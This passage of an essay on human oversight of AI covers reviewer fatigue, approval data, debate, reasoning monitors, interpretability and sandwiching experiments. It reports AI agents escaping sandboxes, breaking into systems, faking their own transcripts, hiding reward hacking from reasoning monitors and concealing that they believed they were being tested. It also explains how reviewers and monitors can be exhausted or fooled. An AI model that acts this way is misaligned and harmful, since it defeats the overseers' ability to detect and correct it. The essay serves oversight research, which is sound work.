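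Training makes these weaknesses more important, because an AI rewarded for winning will learn whatever tactics win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training on mathematics problems reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without solving the task. It also concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Word limits of 150 or less per statement stopped this in the experiments, but left critics less room to explain a subtle error.

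The judge also needs evidence the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. In the software example, she must be able to look up the library version herself, on a system that neither AI controls. If an AI could alter what that system displays, she might do the final check correctly and still approve a harmful change.

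Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Two AIs might trace their disagreement about a switching plan to whether one town can safely depend on a single line for an evening. They can tell the operator how likely that line is to fail and how many homes it supplies, but she still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

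## The view that human checks fail before understanding runs out

Supporters of the fourth view expect human checks to fail before AI's work becomes too hard for reviewers to follow, because reviewers will be too tired, too busy or too out of practice to use the understanding they have. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. If so, the upper edge of the window depends on reviewers' working conditions as well as on their ability to understand the work.

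### What an overseer has to do

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the fullest case for this view. They start by noting that the person overseeing an AI agent is usually also its user. She has her own task to finish, and the agent keeps interrupting to ask whether it may run a command or change a file. To answer well, she has to judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee its possible consequences, and remember the agent's plan and past actions. The relevant information is scattered across the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chooses and the messages between its components, and much of it appears faster than she can read. She can't just inspect the result, because some actions are irreversible and some errors don't show in the output.

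Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents give human overseers little help. Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and they build interfaces around what the agent reports instead of what an overseer needs to know. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but a misaligned AI could exploit them by writing a harmless plan and then departing from it.

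### Losing skill by supervising

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight also erodes the skills it requires. They trace this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which describes how operators get less practice and know less about the current situation as a system takes over more of their work. Operators are therefore least prepared when they finally have to intervene. For example, a grid operator who has spent ten years approving a tool's switching plans may have to devise one under difficult conditions for the first time if the tool fails.

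Some of the evidence is experimental. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who didn't, without being significantly faster on average. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Because these experiments studied learning and writing, they are weaker evidence about whether, or how quickly, an experienced engineer will lose the ability to spot a dangerous plan.

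Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop in training. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward the AI for producing more output like that, and the next reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend any harm.

### More review can mean less safety

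Turan's simulation shows how fatigue could make a system less safe as its reviewer sees more of its actions. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets those below a threshold go ahead, and sends the rest to a person. The chance that she catches a dangerous action depends on how many actions, *ℓ*, she has already reviewed:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Her capacity, *C*, is the number of reviews she can do before she tires. If *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to that point, then her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at a load of 65.

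A dangerous action can get through because the program never sent it to the reviewer or because she was too tired to notice it. Lowering the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so safety rises at first as she reviews more actions, and then falls. The table gives the results for three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
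|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer routine actions to review also helps against an attacker who tries to exhaust the reviewer. If she can handle 25 reviews and only 26% of routine actions reach her, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before a malicious one has any chance of getting past her.

The simulation uses 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Turan deliberately included many hard cases. Some are ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and others are disguised attacks or harmless commands that look alarming. A language model scored the risk of the unclear actions.

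Three other reviewers, all language models playing different characters, labelled the same actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. The most lenient reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Because the reviewers were models, the kappa doesn't measure how much people disagree. If people disagree as much, a reviewer's catch rate will depend partly on who decides which actions were dangerous.

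The upside-down U follows from the fatigue curve, which is an assumption. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers. The model also doesn't account for reviewers resting or sharing the work. With a capacity of 125 or more, whether from one tireless person or several people taking turns, the safest policy would be to review everything.

### What people approve in practice

Real reviewers can do much worse than Turan's, even at the start of a session. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, the company's coding agent uses an AI classifier to allow or block each action instead of asking the user. Before the change, users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

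Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired.

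In the simple model, these numbers would make a veto worth having only over a very narrow range of harm. Suppose that 1% of proposals are harmful, and that people refuse 13.6% of those and, as the 97% approval rate suggests, about 3% of good ones. The veto is then worth having only if a harmful proposal does between about 22 and 111 times as much harm as a good one does good. If people catch only 5% of harmful proposals and still refuse 3% of good ones, the range shrinks to about 59 to 101 times. For the careful reviewer in the earlier example, it was about 6 to 470 times.

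The testers may have had less reason to be careful than real users do. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode was safe. However, its data from real use suggest that many people have stopped checking individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

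Users paid more attention to larger decisions and rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. But it shows that the same product can get people to think about some proposals while they approve others with little scrutiny.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed code changes, known as pull requests, in open-source projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

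Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, and they treat the drop in comments as a sign of less effort. But they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, so the drop could equally mean that the code got better and reviewers found fewer faults. In the projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

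Some people think users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise. Still, some evidence suggests that users do adapt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could work better as long as trouble is visible and they can still stop it.

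### Twice the output and no more reverts

If human checking matters, quality should suffer when people do less of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

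The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments than on comparable human-written ones, which suggests they were still reading the code. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. These findings count against the fourth view, at least for ordinary software faults, though AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for.

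However, a revert rate can miss many problems. Developers can only revert a faulty change after someone notices the fault and traces it to that change, which is less likely if nobody understood the change. Code that grows harder to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The rate is also a share of a growing total, so it can fall while the number of reverts rises. With AI use, reverts per developer increased by a factor of about 1.4, and pull requests per developer by a factor of about 1.8.

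The revert rate is an especially poor measure of deliberate harm. If an AI had put a back door in one of every 10,000 pull requests, about 20 of the 196,212 would have contained one. Even if engineers had found and reverted all of them, the revert rate would have risen by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The results from He and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of whether the remaining human reviews would stop a misaligned AI, or whether the more thorough earlier reviews would have.

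### What European law asks overseers to understand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

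These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026).

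Article 14 mentions automation bias but sets no limit on how many decisions an overseer may face in an hour, and no minimum catch rate. It also calls for overseers to understand what a system can do and where it fails, but doesn't explicitly mention the system's goals. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. An overseer could meet every listed requirement and still miss a harmful proposal from a system that worked exactly as its documentation described. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article that gives its author's own views, argues that a law can guarantee the chance to intervene but not that the person can tell when intervention is warranted.

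### Which failures time, staffing and design could cure

Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue probably doesn't explain most of the misses. A lack of understanding probably doesn't either, because those commands were clearly dangerous. It seems more likely that people who see one safe request after another stop expecting a dangerous one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation and shared shifts to reduce fatigue, but a rested expert could make the same mistake.

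Better design should help more with this. Developers can bundle small actions into larger decisions, ask the reviewer for her own judgement before showing her the AI's, or plant known errors to see if she catches them. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and she reviews 100 a day. She would see a harmful one about every 100 working days, but one planted error a day would give her a reason to keep looking. If her catch rate was around 80%, her employer would know it to within about eight percentage points after 100 planted errors. But people can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, so a reviewer with a high catch rate might still miss harm that a misaligned AI had disguised in a new way.

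Reviewers also need a reason to do the job well. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to be able to override them. She also recounts a report that several contractors who graded OpenAI's models lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

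Spending more on reviewers can partly solve the problem of volume. If one person could read 50 transcripts a day (an invented figure), 400 people could read all of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag each week, instead of the 50 that people read now. This works only while a company can hire and train competent reviewers as fast as its AI produces work. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers would have had to triple to keep each person's load constant. TenneT instead reduces the amount to review by using a short list of familiar switching plans, but its operators then never use some good plans, which has the same effect as a higher false-refusal rate.

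Companies can also let another AI check routine actions, as Anthropic now does, so that people can focus on the rest. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, this would catch far more dangerous commands than asking users about each one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. As with nested oversight, relying on an AI checker means depending on it to be trustworthy.

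Some deadlines are too short for human judgement, however many people are available. People could have approved in advance an automatic response to the Iberian blackout, but they could not have reviewed one in the 24 seconds before the grid disconnected.

Practice can preserve skill. Pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, and engineers could do some of their work without AI, though they would lose some of the time it saves. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If the team as a whole can't, work that depends on that research stops until they can. The audit would also expose a team that had stopped reading what it approved.

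Even a rested, practised and accountable expert may not be able to judge a plan that relies on a concept nobody has, or recognise harm that an AI has hidden from every test. The proposed audits allow for a similar limit. They require people to understand deeply how a piece of work is designed and what its code does, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry understands.

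## Whether people can find out why an AI proposes something

A reviewer who can't find the harm in a plan could still refuse it if she knew that the AI behind it was pursuing something she would reject. She would not need to understand the plan, and determining the system's aims reliably once would be enough to judge thousands of its proposals. The case that no useful window exists would then be much weaker, because it rests on how little of a plan's effects people can foresee. Yudkowsky's objection that transparency gives people no way to stop a dangerous system matters less here, because a reviewer whose refusal still takes effect can already stop the system but doesn't know its aims.

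If nobody can read an AI's aims, a misaligned system can give good reasons for a bad plan, and those reasons may be true. An AI that wanted the town in the earlier example to be easy to cut off could justify its switching plan with accurate figures about the overloads. The operator would still not know why it chose that plan over others that would have worked equally well.

People can look for an AI's aims in the explanation it gives when asked, the text it writes while working, and the activity inside its network.

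### Asking the AI

A language model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by producing plausible text, and it doesn't have to consult any record of what caused its earlier choice. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. It ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for the last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model had learned from people's writing how people explain addition, so it probably wasn't hiding its actual method.

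Models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model, asked whether it noticed anything, and found evidence of a limited ability to do so. A model's account of itself therefore has some value as evidence, but a reviewer usually can't tell which parts come from introspection and which from imitation.

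An explanation can also mislead even when it matches the model's reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar one in British government testing partly to "motivated reasoning". In the misconfigured tests, the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. If asked why it was attacking a company, such a model might have answered that this was only an exercise. That answer would have reflected its reasoning accurately, but it would still have been a poor basis for approving the attack.

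A more capable model can give a more accurate technical explanation, but it can also invent a more convincing false one. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents may look coherent without giving people real understanding. To guard against this, a reviewer can ask for claims she can test, such as which power line would overload if she refused the plan. A second AI could also argue against the explanation in a debate. Both methods test whether the plan does what the AI claims, so a plan that does this but also has a hidden purpose can pass.

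### Reading what it writes while it works

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is better evidence than a later explanation because the model uses it to reach its answer or action. A language model can take only a limited number of internal steps for each piece of text it produces, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan is complicated enough, some of the planning should appear in this text.

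Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, since people or other AI systems can check it for an intent to misbehave. They add that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as with every other known oversight method. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. It could disappear if training changes what models write, or if developers switch to designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

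An incident in July 2026 illustrates both the value and a weakness of monitoring an AI's written reasoning. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

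Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research then examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful small-scale fakery, and it couldn't rule out better fakes it had missed. Developers can make editing much harder by keeping the records where agents can't reach them, but that would not help if an agent wrote misleading reasoning in the first place.

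Even without tampering, an AI's written reasoning often leaves out what drove its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined cases in which a hint added to a test question had changed a model's answer. One model mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and another in 39%. These models are now old, and using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the rates may understate how often a model would reveal long and difficult sabotage in its reasoning. But many harmful choices are more like following a hint. An AI may need no extra written step to pick the one switching plan out of thirty that isolates a town.

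Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A reviewer can refuse a plainly dangerous action whatever the model wrote, but if she can't judge the proposal itself, the reasoning is her main clue.

### Google's training accident

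The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents Google's measurements from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could reduce the penalty by reward hacking less or by writing about it less.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its words alone would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46.

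In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept writing about hacking at roughly the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop writing about hacking in the other run, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on.

The change would matter a lot to a reviewer with nothing else to go on. Even if she recognised every open mention, she could catch at most 89% of harmful proposals at the start of this run and 64% at the end. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 1% of proposals are harmful and she refuses 5% of the good ones. At the start, her veto is worth having if a harmful proposal does between about 6 and 840 times as much harm as a good one does good. By the end, the range is about 8 to 258.

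Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy is part of the approach Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Its drawback is that developers who find a model planning to cheat can't penalise the text that reveals the plan, and have to discourage the cheating some other way.

Avoiding such accidents may not be enough, because more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful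 monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, report an experiment that hints at the same trend, although they were studying something else. They inserted mistakes into the written steps of 13 models solving mathematics problems. Arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% and large models' accuracy by much less. The large models may have noticed the mistakes. They may also have relied less on the written steps, in which case reading those steps would reveal less about how the models reached their answers.

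How readable a model's reasoning is depends on more than its capability. Cheng notes that Gemini models, even weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this than any model available in October 2026, but the test did not exist when Google released it, so nobody knew at the time. A model with such control could more easily make its reasoning look innocent. The difference between companies suggests that developers' choices affect readability, so they may be able to slow its decline.

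### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity. At each step, a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what it is computing. Researchers have complete access to these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

One approach is to train a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a particular pattern. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect the hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe can work even if the model writes nothing about its shortcut. If one caught 70% (an invented figure) of the shortcuts that the model in Google's accident left unmentioned, the share that escaped both checks would fall from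 36% to 11%. But people have to label the examples, and they can label only the cases they recognise.

Another approach is to translate the activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

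Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported their findings with other methods. Anyone reading only the model's words would have missed these cases. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims if the model thinks it is being tested.

Interpretability can also reveal what behavioural tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They also used individual neurons, the units that make up a network, to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful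 text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What Anthropic's team now expects

Researchers once hoped for more. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that being able to look inside models might let people block every trick for getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

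In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team used to focus on explaining networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into text is tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. But the team judges that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment is more credible because the team builds the tools and would benefit from a more favourable one.

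Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it can measure progress.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the older ambition deserves another chance. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to its design, 99–100% of them were. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study of language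 models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

If these results hold up, interpretability may keep pace with larger models better than written reasoning does. Some of the design changes that help networks learn also made them easier to interpret. But understanding most neurons falls far short of knowing a system's aims, just as an engineer can know what every switch in a substation does without knowing why somebody opened three of them. A harmful aim might also be hard to find because it shows up only rarely. One of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied deals mainly with Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

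Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and a tool raises the alarm on 30% of misaligned systems and 1% of aligned ones. An alarm raises the chance of misalignment to 77%, which is ample reason to stop and investigate. A clean result only lowers it to about 7%. For a clean result to bring it below 1%, the tool would have to detect more than 91% of misaligned systems. A reviewer with an imperfect tool can therefore have good grounds to refuse a proposal after an alarm, but a clean result doesn't give her much reason to approve one.

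Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or any other current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Today's tools depend on regularities in how models represent concepts, and these might not hold in a far more capable system. Developers could also make an internal monitor unreliable by training a model until the monitor stopped raising alarms. The model might learn to avoid the signal it detects and keep the behaviour, much as the model in Google's accident learned to avoid the words.

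### Checking the tool that does the reading

Nobody can make sense of raw activations by looking at them, and companies' AIs write far too much reasoning for people to read. A person who wants to know why an AI proposed something therefore usually has to rely on a tool, often another AI, and needs some reason to trust it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the translation method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. The two copies only have to reconstruct the numbers, so in principle they could succeed with a description that means something different to them than to a human reader. Because both start out as copies of the model under examination, a reviewer who suspects the model of hiding its aims can't simply assume that a retrained copy will reveal them.

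She can still test the tool without understanding how it works, much as a doctor can rely on a blood test after seeing how often it is right. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim, then see whether an auditor finds it. In one such test, AI agents with the translation method did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. As with errors planted to keep reviewers alert, the result applies best to the kinds of aim people thought to plant. An aim that arose during ordinary training might leave different traces.

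Researchers can also test a tool's reading by acting on it. If the tool indicates that an internal signal makes a model cheat, they can suppress the signal and see whether the cheating stops. Shone and Dunlap found that they could steer models with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods, so such tests are possible for at least some behaviours. Barrett and colleagues would ask a decision-maker to show that she can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise what she relies on, and to record what she doesn't understand. Someone who had only a tool's output might be able to make the predictions but do little else that they ask for.

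Even an accurate translation of an AI's aim might not help people judge it if the aim depended on a concept that nobody has. The tool would have to use the nearest familiar phrase or a new term. If someone had correctly told the telegraph engineer of 1850 that a switching plan was meant to balance reactive power, he would not have understood the term well enough to decide whether to refuse the plan.

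## What experiments with human judges show

Most of the earlier examples use made-up catch rates for their reviewers, but researchers have also measured how well people judge an AI's work. They usually give people questions with known answers, let an AI advise them or argue in front of them, and count the mistakes. This is hard to do with an AI that knows more than everyone involved, because someone has to know the right answers.

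### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts grade the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both medical research and a lot of misinformation. A method that works for non-experts might one day also work for experts overseeing an AI that surpasses them.

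In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified experiment of this kind. They used existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants could only chat with the AI. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Both tests offered four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. People using the AI scored about 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

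The experiment was very small, with five people per task and 100 questions each. Bowman and colleagues also left out the top scorer in each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the AI, and so could not stand in for non-experts. The others averaged 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. People were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they had more than one exchange with the assistant. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people simply answering the questions they knew and copying the AI on the rest.

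That strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, even if nobody checks the AI's answers. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, while the AI is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 55%. If they copy the AI whenever they don't know, they score 76%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97%, only two points more than the AI alone. This advantage shrinks as AI improves, and it is weak evidence of whether people can spot an AI's errors.

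*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval of its answers, made wrong answers more convincing to people. A reviewer can therefore catch a smaller share of errors because of how developers trained the AI, even if her own abilities stay the same.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

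Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, designed so that people could not rely much on what they already knew. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. They scored 55% before talking to it and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the answers it gave when asked directly.

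Each person's questions included exactly one that the AI had answered wrongly when Recchia and colleagues tested it beforehand. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, or about 38%. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In another 40, people noticed the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that was competently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

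Half the participants first read arguments that an AI had written for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, which is not a significant difference. However, they did better than the others on the questions the AI had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but its result matters most for a veto.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. For every wrong answer, experts thought at least one point on the list was likely to help a non-expert discover the error. People with the list scored 73% and those without it scored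 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, so time and money don't guarantee useful checking. However, a freelancer who looks up surgery for 20 minutes has much less knowledge to draw on than a grid operator who has spent years on the same network.

Other kinds of help have a similar record. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when people were worse. Elasky and colleagues cite trials in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi,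 Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an AI critic in which individual people improved but the human-AI team still did no better than the AI alone.

### Debate against a single adviser

Trials of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer the researchers assign and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Judging a consultant is harder in this respect than using an ordinary assistant, which people can often trust.

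Carro and colleagues summarise the early trials. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they hadn't fully read. Michael and co-authors (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and co-authors (2024) used a similar set-up with both people and AI models as judges. Debate helped the human judges substantially, and making the debaters more persuasive, without retraining them, made judges more accurate. Making a consultant more persuasive made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. Hiding a text deprives the judge of facts but doesn't make the reasoning harder to follow.

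In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 judges to decide whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true or false. They chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions, and recruited half the judges with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued in each debate and one in each consultancy, all with access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

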